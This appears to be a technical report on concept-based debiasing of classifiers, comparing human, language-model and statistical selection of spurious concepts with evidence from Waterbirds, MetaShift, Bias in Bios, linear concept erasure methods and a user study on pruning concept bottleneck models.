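# Removing spurious concepts from classifiers: human choice and automated choice compared

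## Spurious features, concepts and the decision about what to remove

Classifiers learn whatever predicts the label in their training data, including features that have nothing to do with the task. The usual example is a classifier that should distinguish waterbirds from landbirds but relies on the background of the photograph. It does well when birds appear in their usual surroundings but fails on a gull in front of a bamboo forest. One family of fixes, concept-based debiasing, breaks the classifier's computation into *concepts*, units that a person can name, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and removes those irrelevant to the task. The *selector*, which decides which concepts to remove, can be a person, a language model that reads the list of concepts, or a statistical rule. This report compares these selectors on accuracy, robustness, labour and bias.

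In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) turned the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard image network trained on this data reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the kind of image where it did worst.

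The background here is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on robust training, contrasts it with the core feature, the bird itself. A *group* is one combination of label and spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups. The table below uses the group sizes from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). The accuracies for the individual groups are invented so that the average and the minimum match the two figures from Sagawa and colleagues.

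| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy (illustrative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 85% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96% |
| Average, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% |

The average hides the failure because the 56 waterbirds on land carry so little weight. A classifier that ignored the bird and reported only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on all of the other 240. (Averages on Waterbirds also depend on the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, while Roder and Schweighofer take the plain average over test images. Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem.)

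Those 240 images are *disambiguating data*, labelled examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the intended label. Many automatic remedies need them. Without them, Roder and Schweighofer found that worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% under standard training, and from 90.7% to 15.1% under a method that retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data. Large pretrained models that had no training on Waterbirds were also affected. CLIP, which matches images with text, got 31.5% on its worst group, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL got 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background.

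A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as gender, that a decision should not depend on. It can also be a spurious feature, but it should be removed even if it isn't one. For example, a hiring tool should ignore gender even if gender predicted the label everywhere, including in the test data. Fairness studies therefore often measure differences between genders, or how much a model exaggerates an existing imbalance, and may not report worst-group accuracy.

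### The datasets

Besides Waterbirds, five datasets recur in the evidence. One is CelebA, which has 162,770 training images of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature because only 6% of the blond celebrities are men, as *SAGE* (2026) notes. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts photographs from 410 classes into 12,868 sets according to what else is in the picture, such as cats with sinks or cats with fences. Researchers choose which contexts to train on and which to test on, so experiments that use MetaShift can differ widely. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, for instance, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) trained on tables photographed with dogs and tested on tables without them. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*,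 Enouen and Galhotra (2025) classified cats against dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature. The MetaShift scores in these two papers are therefore hard to compare.

ISIC contains images of skin lesions, which the classifier must classify as benign or malignant. Enouen and Galhotra list seven artefacts that can act as spurious features: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Each can be present or absent, which gives 128 combinations. That is too many for worst-group accuracy to be practical, so Enouen and Galhotra report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Chance is 50%.

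*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is the one text dataset. It contains 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, with gender inferred from the pronouns. The classifier predicts the occupation from a biography without its opening sentence, which names the occupation. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles reduced the gender gaps but did not close them. For a simple word-presence classifier, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the classifier's advantage for women there fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. Other words evidently indicate gender too, so deleting the obvious ones may not remove it.

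ImSitu has about 125,000 photographs, each labelled with an activity and with who or what plays each role in it. Its gender skew occurs naturally in the photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that the cook is a man in 33% of the training images of cooking, but that a trained model predicted a man in that role in only 16% of cases. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) use a version that keeps the 200 most common activities and 20,792 images with gender labels.

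### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) predicts in two stages. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which named the design, writes the prediction as $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ turns the input into a score for each named concept, and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. In the paper's medical example, one concept is "bone spurs" and the label is the severity of arthritis.

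In the models that matter here, $f$ is a sparse linear layer. With concept scores $s_i$, the score for a class is

$$b + \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

and training penalises the weights $w_i$ so that many of them end up at zero. This makes the classifier fairly easy to inspect. If "beach" has a large positive weight for the class waterbird, the model treats beaches as evidence of waterbirds. *Pruning* sets that weight to zero.

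The original design needs concept labels for every training image, and these are expensive, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out. A *post-hoc CBM* gets around this by starting from a network that someone has already trained. The network turns an image into an embedding, a long vector of numbers $h(x)$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues represent each concept as a vector $c_i$ in the same space and use as its score

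$$s_i = \frac{\langle h(x), c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the embedding extends in the concept's direction. They then train only the sparse linear layer.

The concept vectors can come from labelled examples. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 50 pairs of images with and without it, trained a linear classifier to separate their embeddings, and used the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary as the concept vector. The images need not come from the task's training data. The other source is CLIP, which maps text and images into a shared space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector for stripes. This takes almost no effort, but CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

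A concept vector may not measure what its name suggests. In preliminary experiments for *SwordBench* (2026), "land" and "water" vectors built from randomly drawn Waterbirds images aligned with the type of bird rather than the background. This is unsurprising, because most birds in the dataset appear on their matching background. The remedy was to contrast the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds, but this requires mismatched images, which are rare in Waterbirds and missing in the harder cases.

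*Leakage* is the general name for information that a concept's score carries beyond what the concept's name describes. Tong and colleagues give the example of a photograph of someone frying food. The largest contributions to the correct answer came from sensible concepts: a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions together were about as large as the top 8. With only the top 25 concepts kept, the model answered "cooking". A selector who reviews only the top of such a list sees only part of what the classifier uses.

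Predicting only from named concepts can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with a hundred classes, the post-hoc CBM with labelled concepts scored 52.0%, compared with 70.1% for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid, which adds a second linear predictor with access to the whole embedding, and it scored 68.0%. However, a pruned concept can still influence the label through this second predictor, which bypasses the bottleneck.

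### Sparse autoencoders

The activations inside a language model do not come with named concepts, and its individual neurons rarely have one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

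Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active on this input, which is zero for most directions. A direction and its activation together make up an *SAE feature*. The term $b$ is a constant, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary with 64 times as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises the total feature activation, which keeps the number of active features small.

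SAE features start out unlabeled. To interpret one, a person looks at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. They might conclude, for example, that the feature promotes female-associated language in biographies of women. *Ablation* then sets $f_i(x)$ to zero or to its average, and the rest of the network runs on the modified activations.

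Ablating SAE features does not change the error term, so any gender information there survives the edit. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Information can therefore bypass the SAE features, much as it can bypass the concepts in the hybrid CBM. A plain CBM has no such bypass, though its concept scores can leak information.

### Proposing, selecting and removing

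Editing a classifier through its concepts takes three steps, which studies often report as a single result. Proposal produces candidate concepts, selection picks which ones to remove, and removal changes the model so that it no longer uses them. The comparison between human and automated choice is mainly about selection, but the other two steps can hide or undo the effect of a good selection.

SHIFT, the editing method of Marks and colleagues, has separate steps for finding, judging and removing features. An algorithm estimates which SAE features most affect the classifier's output, a person judges whether each is relevant to the task, and ablation removes those judged irrelevant. Further training afterwards is optional.

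A selector can choose only from the concepts proposed to it. For ImSitu, Tong and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features and typical surroundings of each activity, then filtered out long names, near-duplicates and concepts too close to the class names, which left 1,976 candidates. For Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra found that a ready-made bank of general visual concepts contained nothing that distinguished the two kinds of bird well, so a conscientious reviewer might have removed every concept the model used. They added beak shapes, wing colours and other bird attributes, without which the same reviewers would have looked much worse.

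Choosing which concepts to remove requires some idea of what the task is meant to be. Marks and colleagues write that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are unintended". Even a feature that predicts the training labels perfectly may not belong to the task, and the training data alone cannot show whether it does. A person can use knowledge of the subject to decide. An *LLM judge* is a language model that gets a description of the task and decides whether each concept is relevant to it. Statistical rules need some other signal. For example, Tong and colleagues tried training the CBM to predict gender and dropping the concepts with the highest weights. Studies often add *oracle selection*, which chooses concepts using knowledge of the test distribution. It is a useful reference point, but it cannot be deployed because that knowledge is not available in practice.

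Removal is where I would expect readers of these studies to be misled most easily.

Pruning and ablation leave the rest of the model unchanged. A penalty adds a term to the training objective that discourages the model from responding to the rejected concepts. Retraining fits some or all of the model again, often on reweighted or altered data. The choice of removal method matters even when the right concept has been selected. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran ten MetaShift scenarios in which they already knew the spurious concept. Pruning it raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Pruning it and then scaling up the remaining weights to restore their original total raised accuracy to 75.0%. In the hybrid model, the same pruning and rescaling gained 5.8 percentage points instead of 9.3, probably because the second predictor could still use the concept.

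Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways in which removal fails. The remaining concepts may partly encode the rejected ones, or the model may have relied on the rejected ones so heavily that it performs badly without them. Ordinary retraining is meant to fix the second problem, but it can make the first one worse. After Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts from a Waterbirds model and retrained it on the same skewed data, "water" and "bamboo" were among its most important concepts. Tong and colleagues saw the same problem with gender on ImSitu, where the model learned to use other concepts that encoded gender during retraining. In the end, they left the trained weights unchanged and set the rejected concepts to zero only at test time.

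## Theory: what training data cannot reveal, and what linear erasure guarantees

Suppose every waterbird in the training set appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background then both label every training image correctly. On balanced test data, with equally many images of each of the four combinations of bird type and background, the bird classifier scores 100%, while the background classifier scores 50% because it is right only when bird and background match.

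More training or validation images from the same source would not help distinguish the two classifiers, because they agree on every image from that source. A statistical rule that uses only images and labels needs a further assumption to choose between the features. Without one, it can only pick at random, which gives an average accuracy of 75% on balanced data.

Adding some mismatched images helps less than one might hope. Let the background match the label in 95% of training images, as in Waterbirds, and suppose that a classifier can read the type of bird with only 90% accuracy, perhaps because many birds are small or blurred. If the two kinds of error are independent, the images divide like this:

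| | Share of training images |
| --- | --- |
| Bird reading and background both match the label | 85.5% |
| Only the background matches | 9.5% |
| Only the bird reading matches | 4.5% |
| Neither matches | 0.5% |

The bird reading and the background indicate different labels on 14% of the images, and the background is right on about two-thirds of those. The most accurate classifier therefore always follows the background and scores 95%. On balanced data it scores 50% overall and 0% in its worst groups, while a classifier that uses only the bird stays at 90%. Removing the background is the right edit, but a researcher who checked it on an ordinary validation set would see accuracy fall by 5 points and might think it was a mistake.

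Ranking features by how well they predict the label has the same problem. On a dataset of films labelled by genre, *FiLoRA* (2026) found that features describing appearance and surroundings carried more information about the label than several features that were mostly related to the task.

### The impossibility result and the ways around it

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. It considers data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each example came from. The *invariant* features are the direct causes of the label, whose relation to it stays the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

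Their example, in its image version, uses handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. In the pooled data, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Two different histories produce exactly these figures:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% errors. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other.
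- Colour determines the label, with 15% errors. Shape matches the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the environments were marked, anyone could see which feature has the stable relation. But the two processes produce identical pooled data, so an algorithm that gets the right answer for one must get the wrong answer for the other. The theorem shows that for any pooled data, there is always another process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features.

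Lin and colleagues then built both datasets and tested classifiers on images where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Told the environments? | Accuracy when shape is the true feature | Accuracy when colour is the true feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
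| EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's behaviour | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in every environment | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Colour is the stronger predictor in both datasets, so EIIL keeps shape in both, even though shape is the true feature in only one of them. EIIL therefore appears to solve the problem if one tests it only on that dataset.

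Many automatic methods make a similar bet, that networks learn spurious features first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for it in a simplified model of network training. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The spurious feature dominates early training if

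$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the background must be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. When it is, matched images for a while have a lower loss than a 50/50 prediction would give, and mismatched images have a higher one, so the loss can substitute for the missing group labels. If the core feature is easier to learn, the same procedure picks out the wrong images.

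*Let Samples Speak* (2025) relies on a related assumption. If the spurious feature is strong enough, the mismatched examples in a class lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own, so the method can find them without labels. It skips classes where this doesn't happen.

Some methods described as needing no group labels still use them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) points out that researchers usually use group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop in methods based on early training. Its own method alters each image slightly after training has finished and checks whether the prediction changes. Rebalancing the data on that basis, without any group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true group labels. The method depends on mismatched images being the ones whose predictions change.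 *ShortcutProbe* (2025) detects shortcuts automatically but still needs validation group labels to specify which biases to address.

ZIN uses extra information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, to split the data into environments. This information must add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. For every spurious feature, it must also allow a split in which that feature's relation to the label differs between environments. In a CelebA experiment on detecting smiles, with gender as the spurious feature, ZIN's worst-case test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra attribute to 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments built from the gender labels. Someone still has to choose ZIN's extra attributes, and must know enough about the subject to avoid any that cause the label or result from it.

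### Removing a concept by projection

Once someone has chosen a concept and labelled examples of it, *linear concept erasure* tries to change the embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative null-space projection* (INLP). For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict the attribute from the embedding $x$. Call its weight vector $w$.
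2. Remove the component of every embedding along $w$, replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. The probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no probe beats guessing the more common value.

Each round removes one dimension. After 35 rounds on embeddings of male- and female-associated words, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85.0% accuracy.

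Removing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is more strongly correlated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets and used INLP to remove information about the writer's dialect, which they treated as a proxy for race. With no correlation, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, it fell from 84% to 67%. Part of this drop occurred because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% it reached with no shortcut available, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too.

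*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why this happens. The paper assumes conditions that favour the probe, in which some features carry information only about the concept, others only about the task, and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. Even then, a probe trained to maximise its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, will put weight on the task features if they happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary.

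For example, let the first coordinate be the task and the second the concept, with points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ having the concept and $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$ lacking it. A probe that uses only the second coordinate has a margin of 1. A probe in the direction $(1,1)$ has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out $(1,1)$ replaces the first coordinate $x_1$ with $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. A task classifier that used only $x_1$ ignored the concept before the projection, but now depends on it. Its score for the point $(1,3)$ changes from 1 to −1.

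Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained on data with no correlation between concept and label, which INLP should not have changed. On MultiNLI, where the task is to spot contradictions between sentences and the concept is the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever concept and label were at all correlated in the data given to INLP. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On synthetic text, when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on the concept than it had before INLP.

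They also examined adversarial removal, which trains the network to do the task while making a probe for the concept fail. This left much of the concept in place on MultiNLI and barely reduced the network's reliance on it in two Twitter datasets. A probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that the concept is gone, since representations with and without the concept can give the same probe accuracy.

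### LEACE and the equal-means condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) do not use trained probes in *LEACE*. They call an embedding *linearly guarded* if no linear classifier can predict the attribute from it better than a constant guess, and prove that this holds exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. Equal averages prevent prediction because, for any convex loss, a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real embeddings as it would if each were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, these replacements are identical, so the classifier cannot use them to distinguish the classes.

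Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding and $W$ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions that are correlated with the attribute after whitening, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For an attribute with two values, the erasure removes one dimension. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that one projection along the difference between the class averages hides the attribute about as well as many rounds of INLP and damages the rest of the space less.

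In the bird example, let the first coordinate be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the second be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The two coordinates match in 95% of images. The average embedding is $(0.9, 1)$ for images with water backgrounds and $(-0.9, -1)$ for those with land backgrounds, so the LEACE formula reduces to $r(x) = (x_1 - 0.9x_2,\ 0)$.

| Bird | Background | Share | Before | After |
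| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | Water | 47.5% | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Waterbird | Land | 2.5% | (1, −1) | (1.9, 0) |
| Landbird | Water | 2.5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.9, 0) |
| Landbird | Land | 47.5% | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, 0) |

Both backgrounds now have an average of zero, as the theorem requires, but the signal for the bird has shrunk from 1 to 0.1 in the matched groups. If the first coordinate also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy at recognising the bird falls from 97.7% to 60%. Deleting the second coordinate instead would have kept accuracy at 97.7%. Pruning does this when the concepts separate cleanly, but leakage may prevent that separation.

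LEACE removes so much because the bird helps to predict the background in this data, and the guarantee rules out any linear prediction of the background. As the correlation approaches 100%, the remaining signal $x_1 - x_2$ goes to zero for every training image. The same limit applies to every method that achieves linear guardedness. If the attribute (background) and the label (bird) coincide in the data, their covariances with the embedding coincide too, so erasure fitted to that data cannot remove the background and keep the bird.

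On Bias in Bios, where the correlation is weaker, Belrose and colleagues report that erasure lowered accuracy at predicting occupations only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction.

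### Attempts to keep the task information

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE (called SPLINCE in later papers), which removes the embedding's covariance with the concept and also leaves its covariance with the label unchanged. This is impossible if the two covariances point in the same direction, so SPLICE cannot help when the concept and the label are perfectly correlated.

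In the bird example, SPLICE keeps the same quantity as LEACE, $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, but divides it by 0.19. The larger signal helps a classifier whose weights are fixed, but refitting the weights can achieve the same rescaling. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE always give identical predictions after refitting without regularisation. With regularisation, SPLICE had better worst-group accuracy on Bias in Bios when gender and occupation were strongly correlated.

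He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, argue that linear erasure has the wrong target. They prove that if attribute and label are associated, an embedding that still carries a linear signal for the label cannot be guarded both overall and within each label. In the table above, for example, LEACE leaves waterbirds with a value of 0.1 over water and 1.9 over land, so anyone who knows the bird is a waterbird can easily tell the background.

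Their alternative equalises the averages only within each label. For the birds, it keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with a multiple of the first, so the background can still be predicted, but only from the bird. He and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,237 chest radiographs, with collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the attribute. A linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 90.7% to 73.1% after LEACE but only to 86.5% after the within-label version. The new method also did better on images without a tube, so its advantage did not come only from preserving the shortcut. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the gain came from the strongly associated pairs. Most pairs were weakly associated, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

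Erasing within labels also needs mismatched examples. If every waterbird is over water, the background doesn't vary among waterbirds, so the method has nothing to remove. LEACE would erase everything in the same situation.

These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. After LEACE, a small neural network lost just 2.1 points of AUROC on the lung diagnosis, and neural networks could still detect the tubes. Nonlinear erasure is possible, but it can also remove useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure often means removing a large part of the representation space, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that more task information survives when the erasure method has access to the task labels.

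### What a person or a language model adds

The value of a person's or an LLM judge's knowledge of the task depends on how closely the spurious feature correlates with the label. If the correlation is perfect and removal works cleanly, a selector who identifies the spurious feature with probability $q$ has an expected accuracy of $50 + 50q$ percent on balanced data, or 95% when $q = 0.9$. A selector who misunderstands the task will do worse than one who picks at random.

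With the 95% correlation and the 90% bird reading, the selector risks less accuracy by choosing wrongly. The unedited classifier scores only 50% on balanced data, so removing the bird by mistake does not lower that score, while removing the background raises it by 40 points. This is one reason to try feature trimming by hand even without disambiguating data.

Prior knowledge can be wrong. Most people shown coloured digits would guess that the task is to read the digit, and a language model probably would too. On Lin and colleagues' dataset in which colour determines the label, acting on this guess would remove colour, the feature that generalises, and leave a classifier that is wrong on most test images. A description of the task would prevent this mistake only if its writer knew where the labels came from.

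Knowing which attribute to remove is also easier than knowing where a model encodes it. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten directions chosen by hand, from word pairs such as "she" and "he", with ten directions found by INLP. A linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the hand-picked directions, but with only 54.4% accuracy after they removed the INLP directions. People had still chosen what INLP should remove, because its labels came from the difference between "he" and "she", but the algorithm was better at finding the many less obvious ways the model encoded gender.

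## User studies: people pruning concept bottleneck models

Selecting concepts to remove looks easy in a concept bottleneck model, because a person can read the concepts' names and reject those that don't belong. To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first pruned concepts they already knew to be spurious, which measures how well removal works. They then asked 30 people who did not know what was wrong with the models to choose which concepts to prune.

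### Pruning a known spurious concept

The first experiment used ten MetaShift scenarios, such as one where tables always appeared with dogs in training and with cats in testing. Each scenario had five classes, only one of which had a spurious object. In the table example, the edit set the weight of "dog" for the table class to zero.

Pruning alone has an odd weakness here. It removes a reason to answer "table" when a dog is present, but the test photographs have no dogs. What they need is stronger evidence for "table" from the other concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also tried scaling up the remaining weights. If $P$ is the set of pruned concepts and $\tilde P$ the set that remains, each remaining weight becomes

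$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\tilde P}\rVert_1}\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose the class table has weights of 2 for "dog", 1 for "wood" and 1 for "legs". Pruning "dog" leaves (0, 1, 1). The removed and remaining weights both total 2, so the factor is 1 + 2/2 = 2, and the new weights are (0, 2, 2), which add up to 4 as before.

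Now take a table without a dog, with concept scores of (0, 1, 1). The class table gets 2 points from the original weights, 2 after pruning and 4 after rescaling. If the class bed gets 3 points on this photograph, only the rescaled model is right. (Real concept scores are projections and can be negative when the object is absent, which is probably why pruning alone helped a little.)

| Accuracy, average of ten scenarios | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned on the test domain |
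| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid with a second predictor | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Fine-tuning, the oracle, trains the model further on images from the test domain. Pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of fine-tuning's gain without any new data.

Results varied a lot between scenarios. Pruning alone raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy in five of them, changed nothing in two and lowered it in three. Pruning with rescaling raised accuracy in eight and changed nothing in two. For tables that appeared with books in training and dogs in testing, accuracy rose from 60% to 78%, compared with 72% from fine-tuning. For beds that appeared with dogs in training and cats in testing, neither edit changed accuracy, but fine-tuning raised it from 76% to 92%.

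These accuracy scores seem to count only photographs of the affected class, at most 50 per scenario, so each photograph changes the score by at least two percentage points. Rescaling also raises the "table" score for photographs of other things. For a wooden bed with concept scores of (0, 1, 0.6), the "table" score would rise from 1.6 to 3.2, above the "bed" score of 3, and the bed would be misclassified as a table. Accuracy measured only on tables would not show this new error.

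The hybrid gained less, probably because pruning does not change its second predictor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit that predictor after freezing the concept layer, using the same skewed images. Dogs still predict tables in those images, so the second predictor can learn its own weight for the dog's direction in the embedding. If the concept layer gives the dog a weight of 2 and the second predictor adds 0.5, pruning "dog" removes the 2 but leaves the 0.5.

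### Thirty people and nine models

Researchers rarely know the spurious concept in advance. For the second experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine new scenarios and recruited 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers as volunteers. For each model, participants saw the five classes, the class to edit and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. The researchers asked them to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, and suggested that these could be concepts unrelated to the class. Participants did not know the spurious object, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine models.

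On average, participants pruned 3.65 concepts per model in 34.3 seconds, so the whole task took about five minutes. The study compared their choices with random pruning and with a greedy oracle, which repeatedly removes whichever of the ten concepts' removal improves test accuracy most. Both methods removed as many concepts as the participant had.

| Edit | Post-hoc CBM | Gain (points) | Hybrid | Gain (points) |
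| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | | 64.2% | |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | −1.6 | 62.2% | −2.0 |
| Pruning by people | 71.9% | +9.9 | 73.6% | +9.4 |
| Greedy pruning (oracle) | 74.0% | +12.0 | 76.6% | +12.4 |
| Fine-tuning (oracle) | 82.4% | +20.4 | 86.7% | +22.4 |

(The 86.7% for the fine-tuned hybrid is the average of the nine individual results. The study's summary lists 85.6%, which does not fit the reported gain of 22.4 points.)

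All 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the nine models. Twenty-six improved at least six of the models, and eight improved all nine. Random pruning lowered accuracy, so the gains must have come from which concepts participants chose to remove, not merely from removing some.

These figures again cover only the affected class, but this time Yuksekgonul and colleagues also measured accuracy over all five classes. For the post-hoc CBM, it rose from 80.3% to 82.2% on average. This 1.9-point rise is about a fifth of the gain on the affected class. Since that class makes up a fifth of the images, the other four classes lost almost no accuracy.

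The results for the individual post-hoc CBMs say more about where people succeeded:

| Class (object in its training images) | Unedited | People | Greedy oracle | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard (cat) | 52.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car (snow) | 62.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Bed (cat) | 70.0% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Bed (dog) | 72.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Couch (cat) | 68.0% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
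| Pillow (clock) | 74.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Fork (tomato) | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 96.0% |
| Television (fireplace) | 42.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting (lamp) | 58.0% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |

The keyboard model alone accounts for 30% of the total gain. For forks and televisions, both people and the greedy oracle achieved little, while fine-tuning added 36 and 46 points respectively. Pruning the ten listed concepts could achieve hardly any of that improvement.

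The way the concepts were proposed may explain this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up the five class names in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and collected related terms. In all four scenarios with a cat or dog in the background, another class was an animal (a cow or a bird), so the list could include animal terms, which are easy to reject for a keyboard. No other class was much like a fireplace or a tomato, so those models probably had to detect the spurious object through concepts that looked harmless.

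Human choice failed most clearly on couches, where people gained only 7 points and the greedy oracle gained 20 from the same list of concepts. The oracle is a useful reference point but not an upper limit, and people beat it on three models. It picks one concept at a time, so it can miss a good combination, and it has to remove as many concepts as the person did even when removing fewer would be better.

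The hybrid gained almost as much as the plain model in the user study, unlike in the first experiment. The difference may come from the concept vectors, which were built from labelled example images in the first experiment and from CLIP's text encodings of a larger set of terms in the user study. A richer concept layer leaves fewer errors for the second predictor to correct, which would make it less likely to learn the spurious object separately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

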